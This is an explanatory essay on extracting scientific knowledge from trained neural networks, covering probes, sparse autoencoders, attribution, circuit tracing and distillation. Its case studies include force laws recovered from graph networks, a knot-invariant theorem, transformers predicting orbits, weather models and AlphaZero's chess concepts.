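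The discovery is new and cheap, and it came from looking inside the model. But the company has to rank a million candidate sequences every week. The spacing rule identifies the better of two candidates 60% of the time, while the network does so 90% of the time because it also uses hundreds of weaker, unextracted patterns. The company therefore keeps running the network. When a competitor connects a similar network to an agent that designs sequences and orders the laboratory tests itself, the company comes under pressure to do the same. A small brewery that wanted to improve a single strain could apply the spacing rule by hand without running the network, so the discovery would pass the fourth test for the brewery.

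## How knowledge is read out of a trained network

To find something like the spacing rule in the yeast example, researchers have to learn what the network represents, which of those things its predictions depend on, and whether a simple rule built from them still predicts well. No single method does all of this, so they usually combine several. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied a typical sequence to a model trained on human DNA: probes, a sparse autoencoder, attribution, and finally a small classifier that works without the network.

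### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations carry some piece of information that the researcher already has in mind. It needs activations with labels, for instance the activations for 10,000 stretches of DNA, each marked as lying inside or outside a gene. The probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

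p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b while the network stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it hasn't seen. The test gives an accuracy score, and w gives a direction in the activations along which the property becomes more likely.

Probes are cheap and often very accurate, but a high score only shows that the information can be recovered. The network may make no use of it. Some of the accuracy may also come from the input or from the probe's own training, which is why the chess researchers compared their probe with one trained on a random network. For microscope AI, the labels are a further problem, because nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of. (DeepMind researchers found directions for new chess concepts with convex optimization instead.)

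### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without needing labeled data. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer of a network represents more features than it has numbers. The network can do this by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. A single number in the activation then contributes to many unrelated features, so examining the numbers one by one reveals little.

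The autoencoder is a small second network. Its input is an activation x from one place in the original network. An encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and a decoder uses z to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z is how strongly that feature is present. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

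loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the numbers in z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily training penalizes using many features or large values.

Suppose the activation is x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.1) and the dictionary has four features: d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (0, 0, 1), d₃ = (1, 0, 0) and d₄ = (0, 1, 0). The encoder produces z = (2, 1, 0, 0), so only d₁ and d₂ are active. Leaving out the constant b_dec, the decoder computes

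x̂ = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0).

The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, and the loss is 0.62. The other three features could rebuild x perfectly with strengths of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Training therefore favors the two-feature description, even though it is slightly wrong.

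The reconstruction in this example is a little too small, which is a common side effect of the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removes the penalty and limits the number of active features directly. For a batch of n activations, the method keeps the n × k largest feature values in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Each input gets k features on average, but a complicated input can have more. In one test, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one input doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

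Goodfire used BatchTopK, as did *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025). The autoencoder in that paper expanded activations of 256 numbers into 1,024 features, with an average of 64 active per molecule. The paper repeated the training with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

The features come without names. A researcher can look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they share, but a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, so language models often do this work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second model then reads 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature,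 and uses the description to predict which ones do. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

A feature with a sensible name can still fail to activate on inputs that the name covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones. This can help, as when a feature for "bank" becomes separate features for river banks and investment banks, but it can also break a pattern that a biologist wants to see whole into twenty fragments.

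### Attribution and interventions

A dictionary lists the features in an activation, but it doesn't show which ones matter for a prediction. Attribution estimates this. It starts from a single prediction y and computes the gradient g, which measures how quickly y would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. A common estimate of the contribution from feature j is

z_j × (g · d_j).

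In the example above, suppose g is (0.5, 0, 2). The first feature contributes 2 × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The second feature matters more to the prediction, although it is only half as active. Averaging these scores over many inputs gives a ranking, so researchers can concentrate on a few features out of thousands.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. For example, a prediction might rise with the sum of z₁ and z₂ but level off once the sum reaches 1. If z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both features get a score of zero, even though removing both would sharply lower the prediction.

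In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and runs the rest of the network to see what happens. To remove the second feature in the example, she subtracts 1 × (0, 0, 1) from the activation, which leaves (1.3, 1.6, 0.1). To amplify the feature, she adds more of the same direction. The activation patching in the chess study and the suppression of "rabbit" in the rhyming couplet were both interventions of this general kind.

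Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the behavior, whether activating it alone produces the behavior, and whether it affects anything else. In one standard test, researchers edit a language model's activations so that it places Paris in Japan, then check whether it still outputs that Parisians speak French. These checks can mislead too. Removing a feature may do nothing because another feature carries the same information, and amplifying one too much can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Even a clean result is causal evidence only about the network. If amplifying a feature in a DNA model raises the model's prediction for some gene, a biologist still has to test whether the corresponding change to the DNA has the same effect in a cell.

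### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a network without explaining how the network computed them. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers move information between positions in the input, and feed-forward blocks then process it at each position. A transcoder imitates one of these blocks. It takes the block's input, h_in, and learns to predict its output, h_out, by way of a sparse list of features:

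z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in)

h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and the loss again combines an error term and a sparsity penalty. Researchers can see which inputs activate a feature and what the feature then adds to the output.

Circuit tracing connects such features across the whole network. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of their own block and every later one. Researchers replace all the feed-forward blocks with these transcoders, run the modified network on a single prompt, and hold the attention patterns at the values the original network produced. The remaining computation is nearly linear, so they can write each feature's activation as a sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions form a graph from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs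 in their study of planned rhymes.

For a single prompt, researchers can make the substitute match the original exactly by adding back the leftover error at each layer. Without this correction, Barez and colleagues report that the substitute for an 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. That falls far short of Gabriel Goh's test, which allows no loss of accuracy. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the network attended to one word over another.

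It is expensive as well. With L layers, d numbers per activation and e times as many features as numbers, a full set of cross-layer transcoders has about

ed²(L² + 3L) ÷ 2

weights. For a deep network, doubling the number of layers makes the set almost four times as large. Training one for Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, took roughly 3,844 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers pay this once and can then trace as many prompts as they like, but few groups have used the method so far.

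### Distillation

Distillation turns the findings into something people can use without the network. Researchers begin with a short list of quantities suggested by the earlier methods, such as the distance between two short DNA sequences, and fit a small model to them. This is often a logistic regression, which has the same form as a probe but uses measurements a person could make:

log odds = b + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

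Researchers can also use symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. Either way, the output is a rule that people can write down, criticize and test.

If researchers fit a rule to the network's predictions, a close match shows that the rule approximates the network, including its mistakes. If they fit it to real outcomes instead, a close match shows that the rule works, but the network may have been doing something else. In both cases, they can test the rule on data from a new source.

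The usual failure is a rule that captures only part of what the network learned, as the spacing rule did in the yeast example. With thousands of possible quantities and only a few dozen patients, it is also easy to find a combination that fits the data by chance.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders

Microscope AI depends most on methods that can find something nobody was looking for. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether the features it finds are things the network has learned.

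Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In many settings, especially for the larger models, descriptions for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. Descriptions for a control that fed the network fresh noise for every word scored close to chance.

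The trained models had still learned something. Features in their later layers tended to respond to many different words, while features from the random copies stayed tied to one or a few. A random network may simply pass along structure already in the text, giving a rare word its own direction, and a feature that detects that word is easy to describe. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network learned. An untrained DNA model, for example, might also yield clear detectors of short sequences, and running the same analysis on a random copy would expose this. The problem may be smaller in some fields, because earlier work on chess cited by Heap and colleagues found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

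Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps exactly k features for every input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

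In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting parts of the autoencoders to random values. These scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The version that came closest still had a lot of room to learn, because each feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. When the directions couldn't move at all, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and reconstruction was much worse. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

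Researchers can also judge the features by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by tricks that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on these new requests. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new requests. The reconstruction also lost some information, since a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new requests, or 0.039 lower after extra training of the autoencoder on chats. The team shifted away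 from basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

Discussing these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test was weak evidence about whether autoencoders decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, because a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts needn't generalize better than one that uses everything. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the large gap still looked bad, but that most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. This is a fair defense of using autoencoders for microscope AI. The harmful requests came with labels, so researchers could train a probe to find them, but a scientist looking for an unknown pattern has no labels to train on.

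But autoencoders may have little advantage even at finding surprises. They helped the DeepMind team notice faults in its data, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first saw similar promise in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but simple methods without autoencoders then did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard on the simpler methods. A project that claims an autoencoder found something should therefore show that a simpler analysis would have missed it.

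### From a feature to a discovery

Even a genuine feature may be far from a scientific discovery, partly because a network can hold information it doesn't use. The yeast model receives the whole DNA sequence as input, so a probe could probably recover many properties of that sequence from its activations, whether or not they affect the prediction. Goodfire used probes to find which biological signals were accessible in its model, then used a sparse autoencoder and attribution to find which of them the disease classifier relied on.

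A feature the model relies on may still reflect how people collected the data. In the DeepMind study, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests was a detector for question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions while the harmful one consisted entirely of instructions. Similarly, if a hospital stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, a network could diagnose the disease by detecting storage time. Attribution and interventions would correctly show that this feature drives the prediction. To discover that it has nothing to do with the disease, researchers would need to know how the data were collected, gather new data or run an experiment.

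Biologists usually name a feature by comparing the places where it activates with a database of known sites. A feature that matches nothing could be an unknown pattern or an accident of training, and its score is low in both cases. The method is therefore best at finding what people already know. Language models that write feature descriptions may have a similar bias, because they can only use concepts they already have. If autoencoders trained on science models favor frequent features as strongly as those in the artificial test did, a rare pattern might never appear in the dictionary. Someone who wants new knowledge has to go through the unmatched features and test the promising ones, which is probably much of the work of extraction.

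Finally, a feature may depend on the training run that produced it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that researchers should not treat it as the list of features the model truly uses. Changing a dictionary's size also changes its contents, as the splitting of "bank" shows.

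Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the small language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction was within about 45 degrees of the original's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though this isn't directly comparable with the 30% because the models and dictionary sizes were different. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever. The stable ones carried most of the information the model needed to predict the next word, and removing even a large number of unstable ones had little effect.

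As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region up differently. Similarly, two people can describe the same map using different directions, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the two sets of directions can lie much further apart than they do on a map.

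Researchers can guard against this by training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur across them. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from such features, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a normal one. The unstable features were active less often, in 0.18% of cases compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. In a language model, the unstable features were mostly trivial, such as fragments of words or punctuation. In a model of DNA or proteins, however, a rarely active feature might represent an unusual mechanism that no one has described, and keeping only stable features could discard it.

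## Whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying law

Examining the inside of a network can reveal a law of nature only if the network has learned one, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravitation, which explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that don't involve planets. A network that predicts orbits well might contain something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or a large collection of rules that each work for only some orbits.

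Researchers can test this best where they already know the law.

### Force laws from graph networks

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used graph networks, which treat objects as points and their interactions as links. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. A physicist would similarly add up the forces on a particle to calculate its acceleration, but the messages need not be forces, because training only rewards correct accelerations.

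The training data came from simulations of four or eight particles under gravity, electric charge, springs and other forces. When a message could contain 100 numbers, it bore almost no relation to the force. For gravity in two dimensions, the true force explained 0.4% of the variation in the main message components. Limiting each message to two numbers raised this to 99.3%. Penalizing large messages worked nearly as well for gravity (99.0%) but failed for charged particles in two dimensions (0.4%).

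Once the messages were compact, symbolic regression could often recover the force law from them. The network greatly reduces the number of formulas to search. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both at once requires considering 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations, but if a network has already learned the two functions separately, the search covers only 2 × 10⁹ candidates.

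Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser a halo's location is than average from the halos around it. They trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos and extracted this formula for the excess density δ:

δ = C₁ + e ÷ (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) ÷ (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbor, and the C's are fitted constants. The new formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand. The new formula has seven fitted constants and the hand-designed one has three, so some of the improvement may just come from the new formula's greater flexibility.

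In a second, more convincing test, the researchers hid the densest 20% of halos, repeated the whole procedure and got a formula of the same form. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the halos it had trained on to 0.142 on the hidden ones, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. Because the formula was much more accurate on the hidden halos, people would have a good reason in this case to use the extracted knowledge in place of the model.

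Two years later, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied a similar method to the real solar system. They used the recorded motions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at 30-minute intervals. The network trained on 30 years of data and predicted accelerations in the following three years with an error of around 0.2%. Symbolic regression then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the part of the network that computes forces. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

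F = G × M₁ × M₂ ÷ r²

The network also had to infer the masses, and its estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network.

But the researchers had already given the network a lot of physics. They built in Newton's second law by having the network divide the total force on each body by a single number for that body, which then served as its mass. They built in his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They gave the network only relative positions, so the laws it learned couldn't depend on where the solar system was, and they randomly rotated the data to discourage it from favoring any direction. The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, which is a real achievement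 but a much smaller one than finding mechanics in a list of positions.

### A new relation between knot invariants

Newton's law was already known, so a project by DeepMind and several mathematicians is a better test of whether networks can teach people something. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained networks on mathematical objects to look for unknown relationships. One example was knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent without being cut. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. The project's mathematicians suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

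They computed about a dozen geometric invariants for 2.7 million knots and trained a small network on them to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant that is a whole number. The network was right 78% of the time, so the signature was probably connected to the geometric invariants. The team then used the gradient method from the previous section to measure how sensitive the prediction was to each input. Three inputs mattered most, and a second network given only those three did almost as well.

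All three describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts the surface of the tube and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs around it. With λ along the horizontal axis, μ is a complex number that records both a length and a direction. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) ÷ |μ|²

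Re means the real, or horizontal, part. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and grows as the parallelogram leans over. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, which has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8. In general, the signature σ is roughly half the slope.

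The mathematicians first conjectured that the difference between 2σ and the slope was at most a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but they then constructed knots that broke the rule. They added another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space becomes at its tightest point, and proved that

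|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot (the large class of knots for which this geometry exists).

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Ernest Davis (2021) divided the project into eleven steps and credited machine learning with two: detecting that a relationship existed and picking out the three inputs. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis argued that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, since the data had only a dozen inputs and three of them carried nearly all the information. He also pointed out that the slope alone predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, as well as the network did with all the inputs.

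This last fact is evidence against the network being necessary, but it's a good sign for extraction, because one short formula captured all of the network's predictive power and the theorem holds independently of the network. The knowledge was also new, and the models took only a few hours to train on a single graphics processor. The result is weakest on the third test, because the team looked only at which inputs affected the network's output, never at its internal activations, and Davis may be right that simpler methods would have found the same three inputs.

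He was more impressed by the project's other example, which concerns a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain kind of graph determines a certain short polynomial. The graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, so people struggle to develop intuition about them. Attribution showed that the network relied unusually often on one type of edge. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting the graph in two and a formula for computing the polynomial from the parts. They proved that every graph has at least one such split that gives the right polynomial. If every split does, as their tests on about three million graphs suggest, the conjecture is true for the groups they studied.

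### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In these projects, researchers either designed the network around a suspected law or chose a few promising inputs. Microscope AI would often have to work with general-purpose networks trained on raw data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network would learn Newtonian mechanics by itself.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions as sequences of tokens, the form in which a language model receives text. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

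To find out what lay behind these predictions, they developed the inductive bias probe, which, unlike a linear probe, doesn't read activations. It is based on the idea that how a learner generalizes from a few examples reveals what it has understood. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines everything that happens next. A model that relies on the state should easily learn any simple function of it.

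The test has four steps:

1. Make up a simple function of the state and compute its value for 100 points taken from different orbits.
2. Train a copy of the model briefly on those 100 values, then have it predict the value for new points.
3. Repeat this with 100 different functions, always starting from the original model.
4. Check whether points with similar states received similar predictions, and points with different states received different ones.

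For two points x and y, the similarity score is

I(x, y) = −average of (m(x) − m(y))²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x, and the average covers all 100 copies. The researchers compared these scores with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. If the transformer had organized its knowledge around the state, the two sets of scores would have matched. They didn't. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

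Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its star, and used symbolic regression to find the law behind its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when the numbers follow no simple law, so these formulas shouldn't be taken as theories the model has learned. The comparison with an oracle is more informative. The oracle predicted the force by looking up the two most similar known states, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

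### Why the transformer missed the law

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model relied on shortcuts, rules that work for a particular task or part of the data. They found clearer evidence of this in the board game Othello. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always predict a legal next move. But when the researchers trained such models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, and this still included a lot of true information. After learning to predict moves, a transformer could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

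The data may also have lacked information the model needed. Lemos and colleagues had trouble estimating the masses of Mercury and Venus, because neither planet has a moon and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around the sun. In the main experiment by Vafa and colleagues, planets didn't affect one another, so their orbits revealed almost nothing about their masses, on which the force depends. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection with a second dataset of ten million pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. They also gave the model two correct answers for each orbit before testing it on the rest. It still did badly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/e^r. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure. However, both datasets contained only orbits, and a wider range of physical situations might have made shortcuts less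 useful.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure mostly to the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, which started out random, so it began with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which points on a circular orbit formed four blurry clouds. Without accurate distances, a model can't calculate a force that depends on them.

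Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to small errors that accumulate from one prediction to the next. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed the problem, and the new models predicted orbits better than those with bins. But they still didn't learn Newton's law. A model given the previous 100 positions learned to describe orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. The dimensions of the ellipse could be recovered from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, while the R² for the force was only about 0.9.

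It became Newton when the researchers let it see only two positions. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9. A standard approximation from mechanics helps explain why. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, then after a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path toward the sun. A model given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, but a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

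The Keplerian models were also more accurate over long stretches, because noise has less effect on a fit to many points. This complicates the premise behind microscope AI. If researchers had picked the best predictor and examined its internals, they would have found ellipses but missed the deeper law. The ellipses would still have been true and useful knowledge, and new to anyone before Kepler.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler world than the original experiment, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun whose mass never changed, so their model couldn't have learned how force depends on mass. They also used linear probes, a test that a model can pass without relying on the force when it learns something new. For microscope AI, the linear probe is arguably the more relevant test, since a scientist who can read a law off the activations doesn't need the model to apply it. But they knew they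 were looking for force, and they acknowledge that a probe doesn't produce an equation.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably described Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The numbers were not labeled as forces. Most of the results were poor. Newer models may well do better, but the test illustrates that a model can learn a law as text without using it to make predictions.

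### Features in weather models

Weather models are a harder case because the atmosphere is far more complicated than an orbit, though physicists know the equations that govern it. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast, a graph network from Google DeepMind that forecasts global weather. Each feature has a strength at every point on the globe, so researchers can map it and compare the map with real weather. The paper reports that some features are physically interpretable. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) takes the same approach to tropical storms.

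Ordinary autoencoders may not suit the atmosphere very well. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that they can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, because they treat every feature as a straight direction and apply the same simple function to each. The paper gives each feature its own adjustable curve instead. In a test on a weather model called SONNY, 95.2% of the new autoencoder's features were in use. This suggests that the autoencoder trained well, but it is little evidence that the features match physical mechanisms, since autoencoders can find tidy features even in random networks.

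A feature that activates over cyclones is evidence that the model represents cyclones. It doesn't show whether the model computes their paths from something like the laws of fluid motion or from many memorized patterns. To find out, researchers would have to trace how the features affect one another, or test the model on weather unlike any in its training data.

### When a predictor holds a compact law

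These experiments suggest that a network learns a compact law when the law is the easiest way for it to predict well. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by limiting what the network can store or take as input. Cranmer's networks could predict well without representing forces neatly when each message had 100 numbers, and Liu's transformers could do so without calculating forces when given 100 past positions. The data also have to vary in the ways that the law describes, so a model trained only on planets too light to affect anything can't learn what effect a planet's mass has.

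Without such pressure, many local rules may work as well as a single law. A large transformer has enough capacity to learn them, and its training score doesn't distinguish them from a law. Performance outside the training range is better evidence of whether the model has learned the law. In the dark matter study, the network's error more than doubled on the densest halos, even though a formula extracted from it still worked there.

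But most of the helpful limits came from people who already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's equations need only two. Lemos and colleagues are surely right that nobody can discover a theory without assumptions, but a scientist facing an unknown law has to guess which ones to make. The dark matter formula is the most encouraging case. The researchers assumed only that halos influence one another in pairs and that these influences add up, and this was enough to find a formula that cosmologists didn't have.

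Other fields may have no compact law to find. Cells have evolved a great many separate mechanisms, so a predictor of DNA or proteins could contain many local rules and still represent its subject accurately. Each rule might be worth knowing, as the spacing rule was for the brewery, but people would need to extract a very large number of them before they could do without the network.

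## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In 2019 Chris Olah guessed that DeepMind's Go program must contain abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could learn them. The closest thing to a test of that guess comes from chess. Researchers can't check chess strategy against a known correct answer, as they can with Newton's law, but centuries of writing about the game provide a good record of what people know. Researchers can also measure whether a player has learned something by setting puzzles before and after a lesson.

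They studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network repeatedly to explore how the game might continue, and then picks a move. Training adjusts the network to better predict how likely the search is to pick each move and how the games end.

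### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used linear probes to look for concepts that chess players already have. Some came from the chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. The team wrote another 116, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of the network and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

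For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. The network also learned roughly what the pieces are worth. When the researchers tried to predict its evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone, the best weights for the pieces ended up close to the values players commonly use.

Segerie criticized this study for finding only familiar ideas. He was right about the probes, since people supplied the labels. But McGrath and colleagues also noticed that the probes' accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing the move or computing something the labels didn't cover. When the researchers broke the activations into patterns without using labels, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. They ended the paper by asking whether it was possible to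 learn something new.

They also found that a network's strong preference can be an accident of training, even when the network plays better than any person. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave the other reply at least 89%. Someone who had examined only one of these networks might have concluded that one move was much better.

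### Finding a concept that has no name

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) set out to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, and then to teach them to grandmasters. PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, from different stages of training, disagreed about the best move. The later version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the earlier one. Each disagreement probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was therefore unlikely to be a beginner's idea.

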